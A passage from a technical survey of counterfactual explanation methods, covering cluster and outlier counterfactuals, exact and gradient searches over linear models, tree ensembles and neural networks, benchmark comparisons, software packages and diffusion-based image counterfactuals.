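where min and max are the distances from the centre to the group's nearest and farthest members. Suppose these are 0.5 and 4.5 for the big spenders. The customer at (1, 1) then has a soft score of 0.33, and a candidate at (1.5, 1) has 0.45. Neither is in the target group, but the search can now tell that extra spending helps. Candidates farther away than the farthest member still score 0, so the guidance doesn't reach everywhere.

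They also tested HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats groups as crowded areas separated by emptier ones. It can estimate how likely a case is to belong to each group, and those probabilities serve as the soft score. For algorithms that have no such score, they train a small classifier on 20% of each group's members, chosen to include both typical and untypical cases. The classifier's probabilities then guide the search, so this version works with any clustering algorithm.

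The tests covered five datasets. For each combination of dataset and algorithm, Spagnol and colleagues ran the search three times on each of ten cases. The table gives the share of runs that found at least one counterfactual:

| Dataset and algorithm | Group name only | General soft score | Soft score for that algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, k-means | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| Biodegradable chemicals, k-means | 100% | 100% | 100% |
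| Wine, k-means | 77% | 90% | 100% |
| Shop customers, HDBSCAN | 63% | 100% | 77% |
| Departing customers, HDBSCAN | 57% | 67% | 80% |
| Wine, HDBSCAN | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The soft scores never did worse, and with the general version the counterfactuals stayed about as close and as sparse as before. But the samples are small, and the rise from 57% to 67% is a difference of three runs out of 30. The general version cut the average time to a first answer from 21 seconds to four on the shop customer data, but doubled it on the wine data with k-means.

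HDBSCAN left half of the shop customers outside every group as noise. DBSCAN, an older relative, also labels isolated cases as noise, but it offers no membership probabilities. It calls a case a core case if at least a minimum number of cases lie within a chosen radius r, and it builds groups from chains of neighbouring core cases. Matthews, Zimek and colleagues (2026), in *ExDBSCAN*, use this rule directly. They pick a core case q in the target group and move the original case x straight towards it until it is just within the radius:

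> x′ = x + (D − r)(q − x)/D, where D is the distance from x to q

If q is 5 units away and the radius is 1, the case moves 4 units. To offer several options, the method picks core cases that are close to x but far from each other. It measures the distances between them along the chains inside the group, because the two tips of a horseshoe-shaped group can be close in a straight line but far apart along the chains.

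On 30 datasets, every answer from this method was valid, whereas BayCon's average success rate was about 54%. The score is perfect because Matthews and colleagues keep the groups fixed and count any case within the radius of a core case as a member. Running DBSCAN again with the changed case included could give different groups, since one extra case can merge two groups.

### Groups with no correct answer

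A clustering usually can't be checked against outcomes, as a loan model can be checked against who repays, and Spagnol and colleagues acknowledge that a "true" cluster is hard to define. The shop's customer needed one change with two groups and a different change with three, and neither number of groups is the correct one. Different features, units or random starting centres could change the answer again.

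Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim grouped cases using ordinary k-means and a version that gives more weight to features on which the members of a group are alike. They compared the groups with categories that other people had recorded for the same cases, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Data | Ordinary k-means | Weighted version |
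|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.897 | 0.822 |
| Iris flowers | 0.620 | 0.886 |
| Wholesale customers | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| German credit | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| Heart failure | −0.004 | −0.005 |

A grouping with a low figure can still be useful. The recorded category for the wholesale customers is their region, and a supplier may care more about what they buy. But the German credit data records whether each applicant was a good or bad credit risk, and the groups are almost unrelated to that label. A valid counterfactual would therefore badly mislead an applicant who took "the other group" to mean "people who get loans".

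On some datasets, the weighted version put all its weight on one feature. It split the heart patients by smoking alone and the German borrowers by one credit-history entry. A counterfactual for one of these patients could only involve a change in smoking. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim treat such datasets as stress tests and exclude them from their main results. An analyst who saw the same feature in every counterfactual would at least discover that the groups were trivial.

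Cluster counterfactuals are more useful when group membership has consequences. Spagnol and colleagues give the example of a company that reserves its premium offers for one group of customers. A customer can learn that buying wine from the company's own shop would qualify them for those offers. Even if the grouping is arbitrary, it affects how the company treats people, so they have a reason to ask how to change groups.

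### Positions on a map

Analysts often reduce data with dozens of features to two numbers per case so they can plot it. Artelt and colleagues ask what would have to change for a case to appear elsewhere on the plot. The user picks the target position, and the search looks for a case that lands near it and differs from the original in few features. To find further options, the search rules out changing the features that earlier answers changed, much as Russell's method does for linear classifiers.

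Their main illustration uses 29 pressure sensors in a water network. They simulated a fault in one sensor, which moved the readings far from the others on the map. They then computed a counterfactual with each normal position as the target and added up the suggested changes for each sensor. The faulty sensor had the largest total.

The method was less reliable in wider tests, where the researchers altered three features of a case and checked whether the counterfactuals changed the same three. When they shifted the features of breast cancer cases by a constant, the counterfactuals changed 42% of the altered features for a linear map, but only 13% for a map made by an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input. Many different cases can have the same position on the map, so a counterfactual may reach the target position without undoing the original alteration.

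### Making an outlier look normal

Local Outlier Factor, or LOF, is a popular way of finding unusual cases. It compares how crowded a case's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. The analyst chooses the number of neighbours, k, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. Find each case's k-distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. Compute the reachability distance from a case p to a neighbour o, which is reach(p, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}. The maximum stops very close pairs from distorting the result.
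3. Compute the local density, lrd(p) = k / Σ reach(p, o), where the sum covers p's k neighbours.
4. Divide the neighbours' average density by the case's own: LOF(p) = (1/k) Σ lrd(o) / lrd(p).

A score near 1 means that the case is about as crowded as its neighbours. A common rule treats scores above 1.5 as outliers.

Suppose a temperature sensor has recorded 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6 degrees above its usual minimum, and k is 2. The reading 6 has neighbours 3 and 2, at reachability distances of 3 and 4, so its density is 2/7. Both neighbours have a density of 2/3. The LOF score of the reading 6 is (2/3)/(2/7) = 2.33, and it counts as an outlier.

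Lowering the reading reduces the score smoothly at first, to 1.67 at 5.01 degrees, but at 4.99 degrees the score drops to 1.46. The reading is now slightly closer to 3 than 1 is, so it replaces 1 as a neighbour of 3. This lowers the density around 3 from 2/3 to about 1/2, which makes the moved reading look less unusual by comparison. A gradient-based search cannot detect such jumps in advance, because the slope just above 5 does not reflect the drop.

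Amico, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *DCFO*, get around this by dividing the space into regions. All the positions in a region have the same k neighbours, and those neighbours have the same neighbours too. Within a region the score has no jumps and a gradient almost everywhere. The search then works like this:

1. Identify the region of the outlier.
2. Keep that region's lists of neighbours fixed, and follow gradients to the nearest position whose score meets the threshold.
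3. If that position is in the same region, return it.
4. If not, start again from there with the new region's neighbours. If the search has already started from that region, continue from another position that it passed along the way.

In the sensor example, the first round ends at 4.5 degrees, where the score with the old neighbours would be exactly 1.5. The neighbours have changed by then, so the search has to restart from 4.5. The actual score there is 1.37, so this reading is a valid counterfactual, though any reading just below 5 would have been enough. The method doesn't have to map all the regions in advance, which would be far too slow with many features. When Amico and colleagues removed the regions, the search failed whenever it left its starting region.

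### How DCFO compares with its competitors

Amico and colleagues ran DCFO on 50 datasets, and it found a valid counterfactual for every outlier. BayCon's average success rate was 84%. EACE, a method for outliers that repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates, succeeded 38% of the time. Moving the outlier onto the nearest normal case worked 88% of the time. Surprisingly, this can fail, because adding a case changes the densities around it. In one of their examples, the moved case scored 1.56 and was still an outlier.

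The averages below give the distance to the closest valid counterfactual on some of the datasets:

| Dataset | DCFO | BayCon | EACE | Nearest normal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.29 | 0.47 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| White wine quality | 0.39 | 0.66 | 3.6 | 2.15 |
| Breast cancer | 0.58 | 1.20 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Triazines (chemical compounds) | 4.2 | 7.9 | none found | 10.7 |
| Longley (economic data) | 2.7 | 1.7 | none found | none valid |

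BayCon had a shorter average than DCFO on only two of the 50 datasets, one of which was Longley. The Longley comparison is unfair to DCFO because each average covers only the outliers that the method could explain, and BayCon explained 60% of them, probably the easier ones. Some of the other datasets contained a single outlier, so a 100% success rate on those means that the method explained one outlier.

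Fixing a random selection of up to half the features lowered DCFO's average success rate to 87% and BayCon's to 73%.

To offer several options, DCFO returns to the regions it passed through and starts a new search from each. It accepts an answer only if no earlier answer lies in the same region. By the determinant measure that DiCE uses, its sets of ten answers were more varied than those of BayCon and EACE. However, the rule does not guarantee that answers differ much, since neighbouring regions may differ by a single neighbour of a neighbour, and two answers on either side of a border can be almost identical.

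### Normal compared with what

Users who want a more plausible counterfactual can set a stricter threshold, such as 1.25 instead of 1.5. Amico and colleagues argue that a low score means a position among many similar cases. This is often true, but LOF measures a case's density only relative to its neighbours. If a gang makes 30 nearly identical fraudulent payments and k is 10, each payment is about as tightly packed as its neighbours and scores about 1. A counterfactual for some other suspicious payment could fall inside this group and count as normal.

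A normal value also doesn't show what went wrong. Amico and colleagues describe an engineer who sees a strange temperature and wonders whether the machine is overheating or the sensor is broken. The counterfactual gives the reading that would have counted as normal, which is the same in either case. It helps most when many sensors report at once, because it narrows down which ones to inspect.

The gap between looking normal and being normal is even wider with fraud. Suppose a bank flags a card payment of more than 1,000 made before 6 a.m., and the counterfactual is a payment of 400 at noon. An investigator learns that the amount and hour made the payment stand out, and can ask the cardholder about both. A thief who saw the same explanation would learn how to avoid the next alarm, but a payment of 400 at noon would be just as fraudulent.

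## Which models a search can handle

The formula for moving a case between k-means groups works because the border between two groups is straight. Most counterfactual searches depend on a similar property of the model, so a method that is fast and exact on one type of model may be useless on another. For example, methods built for linear models and tree ensembles do not work on deep neural networks, and the gradient methods that suit networks do not work on trees.

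### Linear models

In a linear model, changing one feature has the same effect on the score whatever the other features are. One more unit of income always adds 2 points to the loan score 2I + S − 10. A program can therefore work out in advance how much each possible change adds to the score, then look for the smallest overall change that raises the score enough to change the decision.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, do this with an integer programme, the technique that Russell later used to find several options. For each feature that the person can change, the user lists the possible changes and their costs. The programme picks at most one change per feature:

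> minimise the total cost of the chosen changes, subject to Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ ≥ −f(x)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j, aⱼ is the chosen change to it, and f(x) is the current score. The refused applicant scores −2, so the changes must add at least 2 points. Suppose income can rise by 0.5 at a cost of 2 or by 1 at a cost of 5, and savings can rise by 1 at a cost of 1 or by 2 at a cost of 4. Gaining the 2 points costs 5 through income alone and 4 through savings alone, but raising income by 0.5 and savings by 1 costs 3. Because the user lists each cost separately, the second unit of savings can cost three times as much as the first.

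The solver either finds the easiest combination of changes or proves that none exists. If the applicant cannot change their income and can add at most one unit of savings, the best possible score is −1, so the programme has no solution. Ustun and colleagues note that other methods may miss an answer, so a failed search by those methods does not prove that there is none. In their experiments, a commercial solver found an answer or proved that there was none in less than 0.1 seconds. The proof covers only the listed changes, so Ustun and colleagues recommend generous limits for features such as income.

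All this depends on the score being a sum of separate effects. If savings counted only above a certain income, an extra unit of savings would not always change the score by the same amount, and the sum in the formula would no longer give the score.

### Why gradients fail on trees

The simplest decision tree has one split. Suppose it outputs 1 (approve) if income is above 3.5 and 0 (refuse) otherwise. Raising an applicant's income from 3 to 3.1 or 3.4 leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero everywhere above 3.5, and at 3.5 it doesn't exist because the output jumps.

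The penalty formula of Wachter and colleagues cannot solve this problem. The penalty for missing the target is the same at every income up to 3.5, so only the distance term has a slope, and that term keeps the search at its starting point. Raising λ doesn't help, because it only multiplies a slope of zero. A forest of several hundred trees has the same problem, because its output has more steps than a single tree's but is just as flat between them.

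### Following the branches

A program that can read the trees has no need of a gradient. Feature Tweak, from Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*, follows their branches instead. The researchers used it to suggest how advertisers on Yahoo's network could turn low-quality ads into high-quality ones. In terms of the loan example, it works like this:

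1. Take the trees that vote against the applicant.
2. In each of these trees, find every path that ends in approval.
3. For each path, change the applicant's features just enough to pass its tests, with a small margin.
4. Run the whole forest on each changed case. Discard the cases that it still refuses, and return the closest of the others.

With a single tree, Feature Tweak finds the nearest counterfactual, apart from the margin, but with several trees it isn't guaranteed to. Suppose three trees decide by majority vote. The first approves incomes above 3.5, the second approves savings above 3, and the third approves incomes above 5. The applicant has income 3 and savings 2, written (3, 2), and gets no votes. With a margin of 0.1, Feature Tweak tries (3.6, 2), (3, 3.1) and (5.1, 2). Only the last gets two votes, so it recommends raising income by 2.1. But (3.6, 3.1) also gets two votes,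 for a total change of 1.7. Feature Tweak never tries it because no single tree requires both changes.

Feature Tweak can also fail to find any answer when one exists. If the third tree tested the applicant's length of employment instead, each of the three candidates would get one vote and the method would return nothing, although (3.6, 3.1) would still be enough to change the prediction.

Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, compared Feature Tweak's answers with the nearest ones. They used forests of 100 trees on eight datasets and explained 20 cases from each. On six of the datasets, Feature Tweak's answers were between 1.4 and 31.7 times as far from the original case as the nearest ones. On the other two, it found no valid answer.

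### Exact answers for forests

Finding the nearest answer is possible because a forest reacts only to its thresholds. All incomes between 3.5 and 5 pass the same tests in the three trees above, so the forest treats them alike. The thresholds divide income into three ranges and savings into two, which makes six boxes. The forest approves three of them:

| Box | Votes | Distance from (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
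| Income from 3.5 to 5, savings above 3 | 2 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| Income above 5, savings up to 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Income above 5, savings above 3 | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The nearest counterfactual therefore lies just inside the first box. With ten features and ten ranges for each, there would be ten billion boxes, too many to check one by one.

Parmentier and Vidal's method, OCEAN, instead encodes the forest as an integer program. Yes-or-no variables record whether the new case goes left or right at each level of each tree. Constraints keep these choices consistent, so a case cannot have an income below 3.5 in one tree and above 5 in another. The trees' votes must add up to an approval, and the solver minimises the distance from the original case. It can discard large groups of boxes at once when it proves that none of them contains anything closer than the best answer so far.

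OCEAN took an average of 0.5 to 3 seconds per case on forests of 100 trees with at most five levels of tests. With 500 trees, it finished within two minutes, while two earlier exact methods ran for over five hours without finishing.

OCEAN can also restrict the search to plausible cases by using an isolation forest, which detects unusual cases by how few random splits it takes to separate them from the rest. An isolation forest is made of trees, so its conditions fit into the same programme. On credit card data, none of the nearest counterfactuals passed this test. Requiring plausibility increased the distance to the counterfactuals from 0.03 to 0.56, so the nearest answers had been close largely because they were implausible.

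Exact search on trees has since become faster. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) introduced CPCF, which searches directly over the ranges between thresholds. On ten datasets, again with 100 trees of up to five levels, its median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. These times include setting up the problem, which earlier papers usually left out. When every tree casts a single vote instead of giving a probability, a method that translates the forest into logical formulas was usually faster than CPCF.

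Khouna and colleagues note that extending CPCF beyond trees would require a different representation. CPCF divides each feature into ranges separately, but the boundary of a network or a linear model can depend on several features at once. For example, if the boundary is 2I + S = 10, where I is income and S is savings, there is no fixed income threshold because the income needed depends on savings.

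A lender that has to answer thousands of applicants can do most of the computation in advance. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) merges a forest into labelled boxes once and builds an index for finding the nearest one. Exact answers then took from a few milliseconds to a fraction of a second for forests of 100 trees. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees, the datasets had at most 23 features, and the lender would have to repeat the preparation whenever it retrained its model.

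### Smoothing the steps

Another way to search a forest is to make a smooth copy of it and follow the copy's gradient. FOCUS, from Lucic and Haned (2019), *FOCUS*, replaces each yes-or-no test with a gradual transition. For the tree that approves incomes above 3.5, the smooth version is

> p(I) = 1 / (1 + e^(−σ(I − 3.5)))

where σ (sigma) sets how steep the transition is. With σ = 2, an applicant with an income of 3 gets a value of 0.27, and the slope there is 0.39. The search can now tell that more income helps. With σ = 20, the copy is much closer to the real tree, but the applicant's value is 0.00005 and the slope is only 0.0009. The better the copy, the flatter it becomes away from the thresholds, so someone has to find a compromise.

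FOCUS checks its answers against the original forest, so an inaccurate copy cannot produce a false counterfactual, though it may still misdirect the search. The copies that Lucic and Haned used agreed with the original models on at least 70% of cases.

FOCUS found a valid answer for every case in all 42 tests, partly because the researchers had chosen its settings to achieve this. In the 36 tests that compared it with Feature Tweak, FOCUS gave closer answers on average in 20 and Feature Tweak in eight, and the difference was not significant in the other eight. FOCUS did best on ensembles, while Feature Tweak usually did better on single trees, as expected from its guarantee. The researchers removed all categorical features from the data, so the tests do not show how FOCUS would handle a feature like occupation.

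### Gradient descent on neural networks

A search can use a neural network directly, without a smooth copy. A typical network consists of layers of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output bends where a sum crosses zero but is linear in between, so it has a gradient almost everywhere. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes the slopes for all the features in a single pass.

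This convenience has shaped the field. In the survey by Karimi and colleagues, differentiable models were the type that the most methods supported.

A search that follows the gradient can still fail. A unit that outputs max(0, I − 3.5) is as flat below 3.5 as the one-split tree. In a large network other units usually provide a slope, but it only shows how the score changes near the current point. Suppose extra savings raise an applicant's score slightly and then stop helping, while extra income lowers it at first and later leads to approval. The search will increase savings and get stuck when they stop helping. Starting from other points may help, but even many attempts can't prove that there is no closer answer.

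Someone without access to the network's internals can estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly and running the model again. Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, included two versions of one tool, one that uses the network's weights and one that makes such estimates. With 100 features, the simplest estimate adds about 100 queries to each step of the search. Estimating the gradient doesn't make the method work on trees either, because the estimated slope is also zero unless the trial change happens to cross a threshold.

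### Exact search on a network

An integer programme can also search a network exactly, but first it has to express each ReLU through linear conditions. Suppose the weighted sum a can only lie between a negative number L and a positive number U. The unit's output y then needs one yes-or-no variable, z, and four conditions:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ a
- y ≤ a − L(1 − z)
- y ≤ Uz

If z is 1, the third condition becomes y ≤ a. Since y ≥ a as well, y must equal a. If z is 0, the fourth condition becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0. Therefore, z indicates whether the unit is on or off.

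For example, a unit might compute a = I + S − 6, where income I ranges from 0 to 6 and savings S from 0 to 4. Then L is −6 and U is 4. For the applicant at (3, 2), a is −1. Setting z to 1 would require y to be at most −1 and at least 0, which is impossible, so z is 0 and the output is 0. At (4, 3), a is 1, which rules out z = 0, and the output is 1.

Each unit whose sum could be positive or negative doubles the number of on-off patterns. Ten such units have 1,024 patterns, and a small network with 96 units has up to 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Many of these patterns are impossible, and the solver can discard others in groups, as it does for forests.

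To check whether it can discard a group, the solver usually starts by letting z take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem much easier and gives a distance that no answer in the group can be closer than. If that distance is greater than the distance to the best answer so far, the solver can ignore the whole group. But the relaxed unit may behave quite differently from the real one. For the applicant at (3, 2), the last two conditions become y ≤ 5 − 6z and y ≤ 4z, so with z = 0.5 the output could be as high as 2, while the real output is 0.

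Tighter limits reduce this error. If income could only range from 3 to 4 and savings from 2 to 3, L would be −1 and U would be 1, and the relaxed unit would also have to output 0 at (3, 2). Tight limits are hard to obtain in deeper layers, because each unit's inputs are the outputs of earlier units and the uncertainty builds up. With looser limits, the solver can discard fewer groups and has to examine more patterns.

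A theoretical result suggests that no encoding will remove the difficulty entirely. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) considers whether changing at most k yes-or-no features can alter a model's decision. For a linear model, this is easy to settle by changing the features that move the score most. For neural networks with hidden layers, the paper proves that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but a method that was fast on every network would also give fast solutions to many other problems that have no known fast method.

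Such results concern the worst case. Tolomei and colleagues note that their version of the problem for tree ensembles is also NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult, yet solvers handle forests of several hundred trees. In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) used integer programming to find counterfactuals guaranteed to be the nearest for small neural networks on three tabular datasets, in times comparable to those of gradient methods. This is encouraging for tables with a few dozen features, but it is little evidence that the approach would work for networks with thousands or millions of units.

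### Searching with queries alone

A search that only submits inputs and reads decisions can run on almost any model. Along a single feature, it can need very few queries. If the bank refuses an income of 3 and approves 5, the search can test the midpoint, keep the half in which the decision changes, and repeat, which locates the threshold to within 0.002 in ten queries. This works equally well on a linear model, the one-split tree or a network, as long as the search has already found an approved case to start from.

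With several features, the search must also choose a direction. Trying ten values for each of two features takes 100 queries, but for ten features it takes ten billion. Practical tools therefore sample cases instead of trying every combination. Growing Spheres, for example, tests random cases in a widening region around the applicant until one gets a different decision, then undoes any unnecessary changes.

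Even sampling can require many queries. The version of DiCE in Tabei's experiments used 10,000 per case, which would take nearly three hours at one query per second. This could be impractical with an online form that limits how often people can submit it.

Queries alone also cannot prove that an answer is the nearest, because the model might approve a closer case that the search never tried. If a quirk in training led a model to approve incomes from 3.2 to 3.3, a search in steps of 0.5 could miss that range.

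Some tools that don't need the model's internals still need other information. In the comparison by Mazzine and Martens, LORE requires access to the data, and the version of SEDC for tables requires the average of each feature. Despite its name, MACE (Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations) has to read the model's internals because it translates the model into logical formulas.

Ahmed and colleagues tested Growing Spheres in their Recourse Bench framework on four datasets, with a linear model and a neural network. Growing Spheres found a valid answer for every case, but its answers could be much farther from the original case than the nearest valid one. For the linear credit model, Wachter and colleagues' method also found a valid answer for every case, and the answers from Growing Spheres were on average nearly 12 times as far from the original cases as the answers from that method.

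### Twenty-seven methods on the same models

Recourse Bench separates the data, their preparation, the model, the recourse method and the evaluation, so that users can change one without rewriting the others. It contains 27 methods, and its main tests use four tabular datasets about income, rearrest (COMPAS), house prices and credit. For each combination of method, model and dataset, Ahmed and colleagues explained up to 50 cases with an unfavourable prediction. They sort the methods into six families:

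- Eight follow gradients.
- Six solve constraints or follow the branches of trees.
- Six use a second network that learns to represent or generate realistic cases, and search through that.
- Three fit a simple approximation, or surrogate, to the model near the case.
- Two search by trial and error, including Growing Spheres.
- Two search existing cases, including FACE.

The four model types are a linear model, a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, a random forest of 100 trees with no depth limit, and a Bayesian network. The last is a neural network that averages over many possible settings of its weights to estimate its own uncertainty. The published results cover the following combinations:

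| Methods | Linear | Neural network | Random forest | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 methods, including Wachter's, DiCE and Growing Spheres | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| APAS, SNS and Diverse Dist. | No | Yes | No | No |
| Feature Tweak | No | No | Yes | No |
| CLUE | No | No | No | Yes |

The paper's own list of supported models is somewhat broader. It includes Growing Spheres and CFRL, which trains a generator by trial and error, as usable with trees. It lists Feature Tweak for trees only, and Wachter's method and DiCE for differentiable models only. DiCE also has the sampling version that Tabei used, so the models a tool supports can depend on its version.

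Of the 22 methods tested on both the linear model and the neural network, 18 had perfect validity on the linear COMPAS model. Only eight of these kept it on the network. The table shows some of the results, along with averages from a separate test that repeated the COMPAS experiment with four random samples of cases:

| Method | Linear model | Neural network | Neural network, average of four samples |
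|---|---|---|---|
| CFVAE | 100% | 38% | 77% |
| LARR | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Wachter | 100% | 74% | 87.5% |
| PROBE | 100% | 68% | 73.5% |
| REVISE | 100% | 70% | 81.5% |
| DiCE | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CoGS | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gravitational | 10% | 80% | 80.5% |

LARR uses a linear surrogate, which can suggest changes that still lead to a refusal. Suppose each unit of income adds 2 points up to an income of 3.5 but only 1 point after that. For the applicant with an income of 3 and a score of −2, a straight-line approximation predicts approval at an income of 4. The actual score there is −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the applicant is still refused. Something similar may have happened to LARR on COMPAS, though its validity on the neural networks for the other three datasets was between 72% and 100%.

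The 38% validity for CFVAE, which generates its answers with a trained network, is doubtful. CFVAE's validity varied by only about three percentage points around 77% across the four samples, so the choice of cases explains little of the gap between 38% and 77%. DiCE's average distance on the linear model also differs between the two tests, at 0.35 and 1.25. On the income and credit data, CFVAE had perfect validity with both models.

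The evidence about Wachter's method is more consistent. Its validity was lower on the neural network than on the linear model for all four datasets, although the drop on the housing data was only from 98% to 96%. PROBE, a gradient method meant to give answers that stay valid even if they are carried out with small errors, had perfect validity on every linear model but between 26% and 80% on the networks. DiCE also follows gradients and never failed, so using gradients does not by itself make a method fail on networks. Ahmed and colleagues mostly kept each method's published settings, and they wrote their own version of Wachter's method because the original code was unavailable. Better settings might have narrowed the gap between linear models and networks.

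Wachter's search missed counterfactuals that existed for the applicants. On the COMPAS network, ten other methods, including two not tested on the linear model, found a valid counterfactual for every case.

The running times in the paper's tables are totals for up to 50 cases. Wachter's method took 40.2 seconds for the COMPAS network, 37.7 for credit and 8.0 for income, which is under a second per case, consistent with the paper's text. Feature Tweak took 40,757 seconds on the credit forest, more than 11 hours in total and over 13 minutes per case. In Parmentier and Vidal's tests, it averaged under 30 seconds per case wherever it succeeded. Their trees had at most five levels, while those in the credit forest had no depth limit, so Feature Tweak probably had far more paths to try.

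ProPlace, which solves constraints to find plausible answers that survive small changes to the model, ran much more slowly on a neural network than on a linear model. It took 12 to 17 times as long on three of the datasets, and on the housing data its total time rose from 4.5 seconds to 2,204 seconds, a factor of 485. The network had only two hidden layers and 96 hidden units. Testing a method only on linear models can therefore be misleading, but these results don't show how any of these methods would perform on a much deeper network.

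## From tables to images and text

A table comes with information that a counterfactual search can use. Its columns have names, so an answer can be given in terms of income or savings. They have units and ranges, so a program can distinguish a large change from a small one. Someone can also mark the columns that a person is able to change.

Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, a paper on a package of the same name for the programming language R, define most qualities of a good counterfactual by means of columns. For proximity they use the Gower distance:

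> d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σⱼ δⱼ

Here p is the number of columns. For a numerical column, δⱼ is the size of the change divided by the column's range in the data. For a categorical column, it is 0 if the value stays the same and 1 if it changes. Suppose incomes in the bank's data range from 0 to 10 and savings from 0 to 20, and a third column records whether the applicant rents or owns their home. One more unit of income is then a distance of 0.1/3 ≈ 0.03, and a switch from renting to owning is 1/3 ≈ 0.33. This treats buying a home as ten times as big a step as earning one more unit of income. The bank may disagree with that ratio, but it can see it and adjust it. Sparsity also counts columns, and the user sets limits on changes column by column.

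A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. They all have the same unit and range, but none has a stable meaning, because a pixel that belongs to a face in one photograph may belong to a wall in the next. Nobody can say in advance which pixels would change if a man shaved off his beard. Text is made of words, which are more meaningful units than pixels, but sentences differ in length, the same word can play different roles in different places, and a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

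### What current software accepts

Most general-purpose packages are designed for tabular data. Dandl and colleagues report that most Python libraries handle only classification and focus on methods that return a single counterfactual. One of these libraries is CARLA, which Furman and colleagues describe as among the earliest and most widely adopted. It collects many methods but runs their original code, which often accepts models from only one machine-learning library.

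The R package contains the What-If Tool's lookup, NICE, and MOC (multi-objective counterfactuals). Dandl and colleagues extended the first two so that all three can return several answers and handle regression models, which predict a quantity. Applying NICE to regression required a new definition of a correctly predicted case, because a predicted quantity is almost never exactly right. The user sets how large an error to allow.

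MOC scores each candidate separately on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. It varies and recombines candidates over many rounds, and keeps each one that no other candidate beats on all four. In one example, a random forest predicted a 38.2% chance that a German bank customer was a good credit risk, and the user asked for at least 60%. MOC returned 53 answers, but only 22 reached the target, because it can keep a near miss that does well on the other three goals. All 22 changed the size of the loan. One of them reduced it from 12,680 to 7,460 and changed nothing else, which raised the predicted chance to 67.8%.

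MATLAB, a commercial program for numerical computing, added a similar function called *counterfactuals* in its 2026 release. According to MathWorks' documentation, the function accepts only models that choose between two categories. The user supplies one row of data, can name the columns that may change, and can add an outlier detector to reject unusual answers. The function returns ten answers by default, but several may change the same thing. In the documentation's first example, about a company with a poor predicted credit rating, six of the ten answers raise the same financial ratio by different amounts and change nothing else.

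CEL, the benchmark by Furman and colleagues, covers five regression datasets and 13 classification datasets. For regression, the target was an increase of 20% of the outcome's range. The two methods they compared missed this target by about 0.1 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about half the requested increase. This is much weaker than the near-perfect validity of most methods on the classification datasets. CEL also includes methods that look for a single change that works for everybody. One of these, AReS, was valid for only 17% of cases in the census data.

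| Software | Task | Models | Answers per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | Classification, as first published | Differentiable, or any with the sampling version | Several |
| CARLA | Classification | Depends on the method | Usually one |
| *counterfactuals* for R | Classification and regression | Any, through a wrapper | Several |
| *counterfactuals* for MATLAB | Two categories only | Ten types, including trees and neural networks | Ten by default |
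| CEL | Classification and regression | Neural networks and linear models | Depends on the method |

All five require a row of features as input. CEL includes images of handwritten digits, but each is small enough to fit into 64 numerical columns, and Furman and colleagues leave more complex kinds of data to future work. Researchers have also developed many counterfactual methods for images and text, but those methods need something to replace the columns, usually another trained model.

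### Changes too small to see

For a deep network that classifies photographs, the nearest counterfactual is usually the original picture plus invisible noise. The earlier example with 10,000 features showed how many tiny changes can add up, and a photograph has far more values to change. Suppose each of the 150,528 values runs from 0 to 1, the score rises with some values and falls with others at a slope of 0.01, and it must rise by 5 points. Shifting every value by 0.0033 in the direction that raises the score is enough, since 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0033 ≈ 5. That shift is smaller than the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which has 256 of them. In a real network the slopes vary and change as the image changes, but the small effects add up in much the same way.

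*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses a classifier that separates smiling from unsmiling faces to illustrate the problem. The paper calls an altered picture a false counterfactual if the alteration changes the decision but gives no information about the concepts the classifier relies on.

A stricter limit on distance would only make the noise fainter. The search must stay among realistic pictures, and most recent methods use a generative model, or generator, to keep it there.

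### Searching with a diffusion model

Diffusion models have become the most common choice. They learn to remove noise from pictures, and by doing so step by step they can turn pure noise into a convincing photograph. *FiRe* (2026) traces their use for counterfactuals to a method called DiME, which lets the classifier steer the removal of noise. A faster successor, FastDiME, works roughly like this when the goal is to make a face count as smiling:

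1. Add random noise to the photograph, enough to hide the details but not the overall composition.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the noise, and subtract it to get a rough version of the clean picture.
3. Run the classifier on this rough version and compute the gradient towards "smiling".
4. Remove a little of the noise and nudge the picture in the direction of the gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, then run the classifier on the finished picture.

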